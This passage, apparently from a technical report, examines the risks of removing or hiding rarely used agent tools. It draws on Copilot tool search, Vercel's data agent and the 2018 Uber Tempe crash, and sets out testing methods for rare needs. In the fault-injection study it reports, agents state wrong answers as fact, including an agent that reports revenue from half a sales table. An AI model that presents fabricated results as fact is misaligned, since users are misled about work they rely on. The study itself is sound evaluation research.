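GitHub also measured coverage, which is how often the model can already see the right tool when it needs it. Coverage was 69.0 percent with the default list, 87.5 percent when a language model chose the tools, and 94.5 percent when the tools were chosen by matching their embeddings to the request's. *Solving MCP Tool Overload* (U, Peet and Kirschner, 2026), a draft post by the VS Code team, describes what appears to be the same test, with 200 scenarios and a slightly lower figure of 93.0 percent for embeddings. The default list therefore lacked the right tool in 62 scenarios, and embedding matching missed it in 11 to 14. A test this small would almost certainly miss a need that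 arises once in 10,000 sessions.

This is demotion because the agent can still reach all the other tools. But opening a group makes the model reprocess some text it could otherwise have reused and requires an extra exchange between the agent and the model, and a small percentage of operations fail. When a user asked Copilot to fix a bug and merge the result, the model often opened the search, documentation and local Git tools before it found the merge tool in a fourth group. If an emergency tool were equally hard to find and each exchange took three seconds, the agent would lose 12 seconds, during which a faulty script that deletes 50 files a second would delete 600 more. Matching embeddings can avoid the delay, but only if the user's request hints at the tool.

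The danger is probably small for Copilot, because the terminal is one of its 13 core tools. The agent can use it to stop a running program or restore an earlier version of a file. But the terminal can't fully replace every demoted tool. Killing a runaway notebook from the terminal would also erase the notebook's data in memory, which a dedicated tool might have preserved.

### The tool the model didn't look for

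U and colleagues describe a later version of Copilot that can have more than 200 tools, including those from outside services. About 30 tools, which account for nearly 88 percent of calls, stay loaded. The model sees only the names of the rest and must search for one of these before calling it. This cuts the text sent at the start from about 18,800 tokens to 6,400.

One of the tools the team hid this way was "view_image". When the agent came across an image file, the model had the tool's name in a long list but not its description, and it didn't search for it, though a search would have taken very little time. Copilot began to fail benchmark tasks, so the team made it a rule that core capabilities the model might not search for must always stay visible.

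An emergency tool could qualify under this rule no matter how rarely the agent uses it. But U and colleagues also write that telemetry, the automatic record of use, determines which tools stay visible, and this record can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 sessions need a tool. The model calls it in 600 of them when it is visible, but searches for it in only 50 once it is hidden. Recorded use falls by 92 percent, which looks like a lack of demand even though just as many sessions need the tool.

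The team is considering a visible list based on each developer's own habits. This would suit someone who works in notebooks every day, but it would make rare needs even harder to detect, because a single developer may never have a need that appears many times in the combined records of all users.

The image tool shows that deferring a tool can change what the agent does, even though nobody has removed anything. GitHub (2026) wrote in its May release notes that deferred loading and other changes reduce token use "without changing agent behavior", but that isn't guaranteed.

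### Loading tools on demand in other products

Other major products use similar designs. GitHub's guide to tool search covers the terminal version of Copilot, and Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the software kit for building similar agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives developers general advice in *Design optimized tool integration strategies*.

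| Product or guidance | Tools always visible | How the agent gets the others |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in VS Code | File reading and editing, terminal, workspace search | Searches by meaning |
| Copilot in the terminal | Built-in tools, plus any service the user exempts | Searches once there are more than about 30 tools |
| Claude Code and its kit | Command line, file reading and editing, other core tools, plus any the developer exempts | Searches, with up to five results by default |
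| Anthropic's programming interface | Any the developer chooses, but at least one | Searches, with up to five results by default |
| OpenAI's programming interface | Any the developer chooses | Searches single tools or groups |
| AWS guidance | None named | A filter selects 5 to 10 for each request |

Several products keep named tools visible, mostly because agents use them often. Anthropic's launch post for tool search, *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, describes the tools to keep loaded as "your most critical, frequently-used tools", as if critical tools were always used often. The guide for Copilot in the terminal suggests exempting a service if the agent uses it constantly or if the extra search step isn't worthwhile. A developer could use the second reason to protect an emergency tool, much as the winning power-grid team kept a separate set of actions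 for line failures, but would have to think of doing so. OpenAI supports mixing visible and deferred functions in its interface for long-running agents but generally advises against it, which could discourage developers from making such exceptions.

The search can also fail. In Anthropic's interface, it returns an empty list when nothing matches, and it may not run at all if the service is unavailable or the agent has made too many requests. An agent that finds no tool for undoing a change may wrongly conclude that none exists. Clearer tool descriptions make an empty result less likely, but only having the emergency tool already loaded avoids both failures.

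An agent may also lose a tool after finding it. Claude Code keeps the tool loaded until the software compacts the messages in which the agent found it, which frees space in a long session. The agent must then search again. An agent that loads a tool for reversing changes before a long job may therefore no longer have it when something goes wrong hours later. In a demonstration described by the Agentic AI Foundation, the tools for one task disappeared as soon as the agent asked for the tools for the next. If the agent then noticed a mistake in the first task, it would have to ask for the earlier tools again.

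AWS also recommends automatic cutoffs that route around slow or failing tools. This is sensible when another tool does the same job. But an outage can slow down the tool needed to repair it, and the cutoff could then withdraw that tool during the outage.

Developers accept these risks because the benefits can be large. In Anthropic's tests with large collections of tools, searching for tools raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49 to 74 percent and the newer Opus 4.5's from 79.5 to 88.1 percent, a gain about a third as large. Two models don't establish a trend, but if better models handle long lists well, designers may be able to make more tools visible again.

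### Vercel: fewer tools but more options

Vercel, which hosts websites, deleted most of the tools from its data agent, d0. The agent answers employees' questions by writing database queries in SQL. In *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, Qu lists 17 tools in the old version, including some for searching the data catalogue, planning a query and checking its syntax. The new version has only two tools, one that runs SQL queries and one that runs any command in bash, a general-purpose command line. The agent uses bash to read files that describe the company's data.

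| Results on five test questions | 17 tools | 2 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered successfully | 4 | 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |

Both versions in Qu's listings use Claude Opus 4.5, so a newer model doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The new version was much faster, but it succeeded on only one more question than the old one. If the two versions were equally reliable, a single failure in ten runs would be as likely to occur in either. Five successes in five runs are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. Qu gives an average of about 12 steps for the old version, but one of its five runs took 100 steps, which alone would bring the average to at least 20. The averages may include repeated runs.

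Two of the deleted tools were called "ClarifyIntent" and "FinalizeNoData". Their names suggest that the agent used them to ask what a question meant and to report that no data could answer it, both forms of abstention. The new agent can still do either in an ordinary reply. But in the experiments on quitting, agents often failed to use such an option unless the prompt explained when it was the better choice. Any harm from deleting these tools would show up only on ambiguous or unanswerable questions. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025), an outside review, notes that Vercel's account promotes Vercel's own products and doesn't discuss ambiguous questions or recovery from errors.

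The number of tools fell by 88 percent, but the agent could probably do more things than before. It explores files with four standard programs, grep, cat, find and ls. Chains of one to three of them allow 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 sequences, not counting the choice of files or search terms. Bash can also run scripts that the agent writes itself, whereas most of the old tools had one fixed purpose. Many of the deleted tools were probably redundant because the command line could do their work. Qu warns that this approach depends on clear, well-organised files, and that an agent with poorly documented data would only produce wrong queries faster.

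A general command line can delete or overwrite files as easily as it can read them. Vercel limits the possible damage by running the commands in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, and describes the agent's access to the data warehouse as read-only. In the *OSS Data Analyst Agent*, the version Vercel offers to other developers, the sandbox holds the files that describe the data, and a separate tool queries the database. A designer who copied the short tool list without these restrictions could make the agent more powerful while believing they had made it less powerful.

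A command line isn't always the best replacement either. Goyal's *Testing if "bash is all you need"* compared tools for answering questions about records such as software bug reports. The agent with an SQL tool answered every question correctly, at lower cost and in less time than the one with bash.

### What company records can reveal

Usage logs record which of its available tools an agent chose. They can't record calls to a missing tool, and a call to an available tool doesn't prove that the agent needed it. If the agent finds a slow workaround for a missing tool, the log shows a success. If it does damage because it has no way to stop, the log may show only ordinary calls to other tools.

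Deployed products have an advantage over benchmarks because they run more sessions. Among a million sessions, a need that arises once in 10,000 will occur about 100 times. If removing a tool turned all 100 of those sessions from successes into failures, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, and the loss would not be visible in the usual measures. Companies often compare two versions by giving each to a different group of users. With a million sessions in each group and a success rate of 80 percent, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.06 points. To detect the loss, a company would need to find the 100 sessions and examine them separately.

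GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a risk of trimming the text a model reads rather than the tools it can use. Early versions of a program that shortened command output left out details the agent needed. The agent then repeated work or opened the full saved output, which raised costs, and it completed fewer tasks.

GitHub also had Copilot rewrite one of its own prompts to about half the length. Offline tests showed no problem, but in a live experiment, agents that could have worked in parallel ran one after another because the rewrite had turned cautious advice about running several agents at once into a strict rule. GitHub stopped the experiment, wrote a test for the lost behaviour and corrected the prompt. This fault was relatively easy to notice because it affected routine work. The loss of an emergency behaviour would be harder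 to notice because such an experiment might not include a single session that needed it.

GitHub treats frequent use of the saved output as a sign that shortening the output removed something valuable. Developers could monitor searches for demoted tools in the same way. A tool that is often searched for should return to the main list, but as the image tool showed, a tool may still be needed even if nobody searches for it.

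The companies mostly publish success rates, speed and token use. These measures matter to customers, especially since Copilot began charging by usage. The VS Code team checks in most of its experiments that task success doesn't fall when token use does. But companies choose which results to publish, and they have less reason to publicize harmful incidents than faster responses.

None of these companies reports that removing or demoting a tool harmed a user. The closest cases are the benchmark failures with the image tool and the problems GitHub found while trimming text. It may be that no harm happened, that nobody traced it to a missing tool, or that a company kept it private. Even a complete record from these products would reveal little about dangerous machines, because a coding assistant or a read-only data agent that lacks a tool will usually fail to finish its task.

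## An accident investigation: emergency braking withheld in the 2018 Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the brakes worked but Uber's software withheld hard braking when the car needed it.

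### The rules for emergencies

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which braking builds up or eases off. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² from zero.

When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says that the car alerted the operator at the same time, but according to the final report, the car gave no alert at that point.

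If the danger remained after that second and the car could still avoid the collision within the two limits, the system braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

The car would brake hard if that could prevent a collision, but only gently if braking could only reduce the injuries. This was a form of action masking that blocked hard braking in some of the states where it mattered most.

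Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its capabilities had removed a layer of protection.

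### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her |
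| 1.2 | 43.2 | Recognised an emergency and began suppression |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Handed over control as the operator took the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed before the impact mostly because of a planned right turn at the next junction.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way, although she was walking steadily towards its lane.

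If the car had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly, it would not have needed emergency braking. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was about 74 metres away, and steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. How often a system needs an emergency action therefore depends partly on how well the rest of the system works. A car that often mispredicts people's paths will need to brake hard more often.

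### What braking could have changed

The effect of the withheld braking can be estimated from the recorded speeds. The car covered about 22.3 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. If it had braked at 7 m/s² over that distance, its impact speed v would have followed from

v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3

where 19.3 metres per second is the speed at which the car recognised the emergency. This gives 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph. The impact would have had only about a fifth of the energy of the actual one.

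This calculation leaves out the time braking force takes to build up. Two rows of the next table include it, starting from the car's actual deceleration of about 1.2 m/s². The strongest braking shown, 9 m/s², is what the Tempe police determined the car could achieve on that road.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Calculated result |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s² immediately | Impact at 17 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 20 m/s³ | Impact at 22 mph |
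| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 5 m/s³ | Impact at 30 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately | Stop after 20.7 metres |

So the jerk limit, which seems to concern only comfort, would have eliminated more than half of the possible reduction in speed. The calculation also treats Herzberg as standing still, but immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds, and she might have walked another half metre in that time.

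An outside estimate by Dr Humphreys, in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, puts the impact speed at 24 mph after 1.3 seconds of braking. It differs from a distance-based estimate mainly because it fixes the braking time instead of the distance. A braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so it has more time to slow down.

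Uber's two rules also have to be considered together, because a designer who tested relaxing one at a time could have found little benefit from either change. If Uber had kept the one-second suppression but allowed hard braking afterwards, the car would have had only 0.2 seconds left and would still have hit Herzberg at about 37 mph. If Uber had removed the suppression but kept the ban on hard braking that would only soften a crash, the car would have calculated that it needed 26.6 metres to stop and had only 22.3, so it would have begun the same gradual slowdown a second earlier.

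Volvo simulated its own system with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the upper limit of the system's specified range for pedestrians. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gives some independent support. The same model, sent towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, either avoided it or slowed significantly.

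Uber also ran a simulation, using software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of the actual impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the crash. But Uber had changed several parts of the software, and a car that began braking that early would not have needed to brake hard. Uber's simulation therefore mainly shows the value of better prediction, and Volvo's is better evidence of what emergency braking could have done.

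### Why Uber withheld hard braking

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed emergency actions because the software might detect dangers that didn't exist and make the car brake or swerve violently. This concern had a basis, since CityLab (2018) reported that during one week in March 2017 Uber's cars averaged only 2 miles between "bad experiences", such as braking too hard or jerking. At that rate, a car would have had between five and six of them on each lap of the 11.2-mile Tempe route. But the figure is from a year before the crash and doesn't separate false emergency braking from other rough driving.

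Unnecessary braking can also cause injuries. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* notes that other drivers often follow too closely to stop in time, and suggests that a car could require more certainty before braking hard when somebody is close behind, and less when the road behind is empty. This rule would keep hard braking available where a mistake does little harm. Uber's records include 25 earlier crashes in which another vehicle hit a test car from behind, but they don't show how many followed unnecessary braking.

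Business Insider reported in November 2018 that several engineers had written in an internal email, a few months before the crash, that emergency actions carried real risks if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't attentive. They concluded that it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". Two days before that email, a product team had set a target of at most one "bad experience" per ride for a demonstration. Employees told the publication that pressure for a smooth ride also influenced the design. The timing fits their account but doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

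Rare use was not why Uber removed hard braking, so the case differs from pruning by usage statistics and from driving planners that lack hard stops because they are rare in recorded driving. Pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks weren't rare. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber's training prepared operators for them.

The investigation explains how the design failed in this crash, but one crash cannot show whether suppression did more harm than good overall. That would require knowing how many collisions it prevented by stopping false alarms. The rate of fatal crashes is also very uncertain. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and one fatal crash in that many trips is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2 million (a 95 percent interval).

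### The operator as a substitute

Uber relied on the operator to brake when the car did not. Operators had to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up only about 1 second before. Uber had prohibited phone use and had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even with so few checks, they had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

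Humans are poor at watching for failures in a machine that usually works, a problem known as automation complacency. The less often the machine fails, the less likely they are to notice when it does, so a human substitute can become less reliable as the machine improves. An operator who reacts well in training may not react as well after months of uneventful trips.

An alert at the start of suppression would probably have come too late, because it would have given the operator only 1.2 seconds to act. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took 3 seconds to take control after the system warned her that it was disengaging, though she may have had less reason to hurry because that was not an emergency. For a human to replace the car's braking, the handover would have had to begin much earlier, when the system was still misinterpreting its sensor data.

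Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash. The second operator had mainly recorded events, but could have noticed the danger or the first operator's distraction. With Volvo's emergency braking also switched off, Uber had weakened several backups that could have compensated for one another, so removing them together reduced safety more than separate assessments would suggest.

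The Board determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to address automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. The Board also found that Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transportation department contributed by overseeing automated-vehicle testing insufficiently.

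This statement doesn't mention the braking rules, but the Board separately found that banning emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risks of testing on public roads. The Board accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable in an experimental system that produces false alarms, but objected that Uber had not provided enough other protection. In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, describes the actions of both the driving system and the operator as symptoms of that deeper problem.

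### Restoring the option

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had removed suppression and allowed emergency braking even when braking could only soften an impact. It had also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which lets braking reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4.

Uber now left Volvo's emergency braking on as well. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority. The software now kept an object's movement history when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also returned to two operators per car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

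To deal with false alarms, Uber restored hard braking in stages. It first shortened the suppression period to less than a second and tested the effect, then removed the period entirely. The company reported no increase in hard braking for dangers that weren't there. This suggests that a developer can sometimes return a withheld action in stages and measure how often it misfires, instead of choosing between a full ban and unrestricted use.

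The evidence is limited, however, because Uber reported it itself and the test conditions were much easier. The new tests were run on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop, compared with 27 metres at the car's speed in the Tempe crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also notes that Uber removed suppression while making other technical and operational changes, so better perception may have kept false alarms down. Uber had tested at up to 45 mph in Tempe, and the later results don't show how often the new software would brake without cause at that speed.

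## Testing before deployment whether a rarely used action is needed

Uber did not test the effect of restoring hard braking until after a fatal crash. A team can compare an agent with and without an action before deployment, but ordinary test runs are a poor basis for this because they seldom include emergencies in which the action is needed. The team first has to identify the failures that the action could remedy. It can then cause those failures on purpose, estimate how often they would occur naturally, measure the loss without the action, and check that the agent uses the action properly when it is available.

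In an invented example, a language-model agent maintains an online shop's product listings and has 12 tools. The team has records of 100,000 trial sessions.

| Tool | Sessions that used it |
|---|---|
| Search products | 81,000 |
| Read a listing | 78,000 |
| Update a listing | 52,000 |
| Upload a photo | 17,000 |
| Translate a description | 12,000 |
| Find items (a second search tool) | 9,000 |
| Update many prices at once | 6,000 |
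| Email a supplier | 2,500 |
| Produce a sales report | 400 |
| Delete listings | 300 |
| Ask a person | 150 |
| Roll back a change | 4 |

A team that deleted every tool used in fewer than 1 percent of sessions would remove the last four and keep the second search tool.

### Step 1: Hazard analysis

For each action, the team writes down which failure it could remedy and what the agent could do instead. Safety engineers have a structured method for this kind of work, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In the version that Thomas (2019) presents, analysts define the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how those could come about. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways each control action could lead to a hazard: the action is missing, it occurs,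 it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or not long enough. Designers who remove an action to prevent misuse have thought about the hazards of the action occurring, but they also need to check whether its absence could create one.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply the method to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting, but its email to colleagues reveals what the appointment is for. The researchers begin with the people affected, ask what each values, and turn those values into losses to prevent. The two resulting requirements are that emails must not contain private details and that the agent must notify every attendee whenever it changes an event.

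One cautious rule they mention would block all email once the agent has listed the user's calendar events. This would protect privacy, but if the agent had to read the calendar before moving a meeting, it could no longer email anyone about the change. A team that asked only how email could do harm would miss this conflict.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that STPA looks for unsafe interactions between parts that may all be working, whereas failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a broken part. Both are useful here because an agent may need a rare tool when another tool breaks or when everything works but the instructions conflict. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI and lists ways tools fail, including timeouts, inconsistent results and changes to an interface or data format.

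For the shop, the team needs to examine five tools closely.

| Tool | Failure it could remedy | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Second search tool | The main search tool breaks | Unclear whether the second would still work |
| Sales report | Nothing urgent | Search and read, more slowly |
| Delete listings | A listing exposes private information | A person can delete it later |
| Ask a person | Instructions conflict, or another tool fails | None during the session |
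| Roll back | A bulk update sets the wrong prices | Ask a person to restore them |

This step takes little effort and can protect a tool that nobody has used yet from removal. But the table contains only failures that somebody thought of, and the substitutes are still guesses. A language model can help write the table, though *Who Analyses the Analyser?* warns that AI-assisted analysis has its own hazards, such as results skewed by a tampered description of the system.

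### Step 2: Forced need

Waiting for a rare failure wastes test runs, so the team causes it deliberately, which software engineers call fault injection. Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment in which agents use eight tools to work with real files, databases and a local web server. Software makes a chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Three of the faults are temporary, such as a locked database, and a retry succeeds half the time. The other six persist, so the agent has to find another way or report that it can't finish. The researchers planned an alternative route for each of the 30 tasks.

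They ran four agents through a total of 2,100 runs with faults.

| Agent | Correct result | Wrong answer stated as fact | Admitted failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |

How often agents made up answers depended more on the type of fault than on the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38 percent of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. One agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the system denied permission, agents recovered in 7 percent of runs but admitted failing in 78 percent. A team that injects only visible errors will therefore miss many failures that are hardest for a user to notice.

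In 118 of the runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, and in 84 others the fault changed nothing. Together these are almost 10 percent of the total. A team measuring the value of a recovery tool should count these runs separately, since there was nothing to recover from.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, simulated four faults that make a tool's reply misleading: a request times out although the server has carried it out, a change takes a while to become visible, only part of a change takes effect, or another process alters the record in the meantime. An agent that repeats a 10 percent price rise after a false timeout will raise prices by 21 percent in total. To detect this, the test must check the prices as well as the tool's reply.

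Forced need can also help a team decide which actions to include, as in the power-grid search that disconnected lines on purpose.

In the shop, the team gives the agent a supplier's price file with misplaced decimal points and switches off the program that checks prices. The agent then sets 3,000 prices at a tenth of the correct amount. In another test, the team switches off the search program, and both search tools stop working because they are two names for the same program, so the second is no use as a backup. The team can learn from these tests what happens after a failure, but not how often the failure would occur.

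### Step 3: Rare-event estimation

If the agent needs an action with probability p, random testing takes about 1/p runs on average to produce a single case, and many more to estimate p well. Importance sampling reduces this number by making the rare event common in the test and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the real probability of situation x, and q(x) its probability in the altered test. The estimate from n runs is

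(1/n) Σ f(x) p(x)/q(x)

where f(x) is 1 if the agent needs the action in situation x and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of the run. A situation that the test makes a thousand times more common than in reality counts for only a thousandth as much.

Suppose that 1 in 100 sessions involves a price file with misplaced decimal points, and that the price-checking program is down in 1 in 100. The agent needs to roll back when both happen. The team simulates each problem in half of its runs, so they coincide in a quarter of them. If the two are independent, their real probability of coinciding is 1/10,000, which gives these runs a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/4) = 0.0004. If 100 of 400 runs need a rollback, the estimated need rate is

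100 × 0.0004 / 400 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. The standard error, a measure of the typical chance error, is about 9 percent of this estimate. Ordinary testing would take around 1.3 million runs to match it. In such a simple case the team could just multiply the two rates, but sampling also works when it can't tell in advance which combinations will cause trouble.

The correction is accurate only if the real probabilities are right. If a supplier's new file format both shifts the decimal points and crashes the checking program, the two problems share a cause rather than coinciding by chance, and the need rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Running the same test more times would not reveal this mistake, so the team should look for shared causes in its hazard analysis and in records of past outages.

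The altered test can also undersample another cause of the same need. Suppose the agent also has to roll back after misreading a currency. This happens once in 10,000 real sessions but only once in a million runs of the altered test, so each such run has a weight of 100. Almost every test of 400 runs will contain no such run and will estimate about half the true need rate. If a test does contain one, that run adds 100/400 = 0.25 to the estimate, more than 1,000 times the true rate. Estimates are right on average over many tests, but any one estimate is likely to be badly wrong.

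*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) limits the weights by drawing some runs from the original distribution. If a tenth of the runs use unaltered conditions, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents the most extreme errors, but a test of 400 runs would still miss the currency problem more than 99 percent of the time.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early application to learning agents, Uesato and colleagues (2018) tested agents that drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated humanoid. They found that random testing could miss failures entirely. To find dangerous situations, they learned from the failures of weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. This method found failures and estimated their rate orders of magnitude faster than standard testing, but it relies on the weaker versions failing in similar situations, so it could miss a failure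 that appears only in the finished agent.

Kim and colleagues did something similar with language models solving math word problems. They varied the names and numbers in each problem and found that a few values caused most of the errors. In one problem, about 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's mistakes occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Concentrating the tests on such values reduced the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156. But they could only identify these values after observing some failures, and they left out problems where failures were too rare. A team with no examples of an emergency would have to use its hazard analysis or a weaker agent to decide where to start testing.

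In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep the request fixed and estimate how often a model's random choices lead to a rare output. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then reweight the results to correct for this. With 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary testing needs, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They found that harmless-looking changes in a request's wording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is a poor guide to others.

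Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended estimation to events as rare as one in a billion by training a modified copy of the model to produce them more often. For the rarest events in one group of tests, this was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling. On the smaller of their two models, 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the correct value. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to settle a close decision about removing a tool. Both models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid training a second model by repeatedly shifting sampling towards the unfinished outputs that seem most likely to lead to the event.

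Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They estimate each request's probability of producing an unwanted behaviour and study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows. For example, suppose 1 request in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁵. The size of the exponent has fallen by a sixth, from 6 to 5. In their model, it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in requests, so 1 request in 100,000 would have a probability above about 1 in 3,000 (10^−3.47).

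One study used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability of a behavior among 90,000 requests. For misuse, 86 percent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, so it can't predict the effects of a new kind of emergency.

Varying a model's outputs and varying its situation help with different parts of the decision. The need for a rollback depends largely on files and outages, so the shop's team has to vary those. To estimate how often the agent would delete a listing by mistake, the team could keep the situation fixed and sample the agent's choices. The team finds no common cause for the file errors and the outages, and estimates the need for a rollback at 1 in 10,000.

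### Step 4: Removal tests

A removal test puts the agent through the same forced failures with and without an action and compares the results. Nothing else should differ between the two versions. Mansoor and colleagues used the same random seeds for every method they compared so that each faced the same sequence of faults, and a removal test can do the same.

Kaynar and colleagues ran a similar test. Their standard setup prevented agents from repairing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of recovery from permission faults rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0 to 4.2 percent. Because the same action can help one model much more than another, a team that switches models has to repeat its removal tests.

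In the shop, wrong prices cause an average loss of $100 if the agent rolls back promptly, $1,000 if it asks a person instead, and $9,000 if it does neither. With all its tools, the agent rolls back in 40 percent of the forced failures and asks a person in the rest. The last column of the table shows the extra loss divided by 10,000, because the failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions.

| Tools removed | Average loss per failure | Removal cost per session |
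|---|---|---|
| None | $640 | None |
| Second search tool | $640 | None |
| Roll back | $1,000 | 3.6 cents |
| Ask a person | $5,440 | 48 cents |
| Roll back and ask a person | $9,000 | 83.6 cents |

Removing the last two tools together costs far more than 51.6 cents, the sum of their separate removal costs, because each partly backs up the other. The team can limit its group tests to tools listed as substitutes in its hazard table. Running each version through 400 forced failures is practical, whereas waiting for 400 natural ones would take about 4 million sessions.

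If every extra tool on the list costs 4 cents per session in tokens and ordinary mistakes, deleting roll back would appear to save 0.4 cents per session. But this result applies to an agent that uses the tool in only 40 percent of the failures that require it.

### Step 5: Use tests

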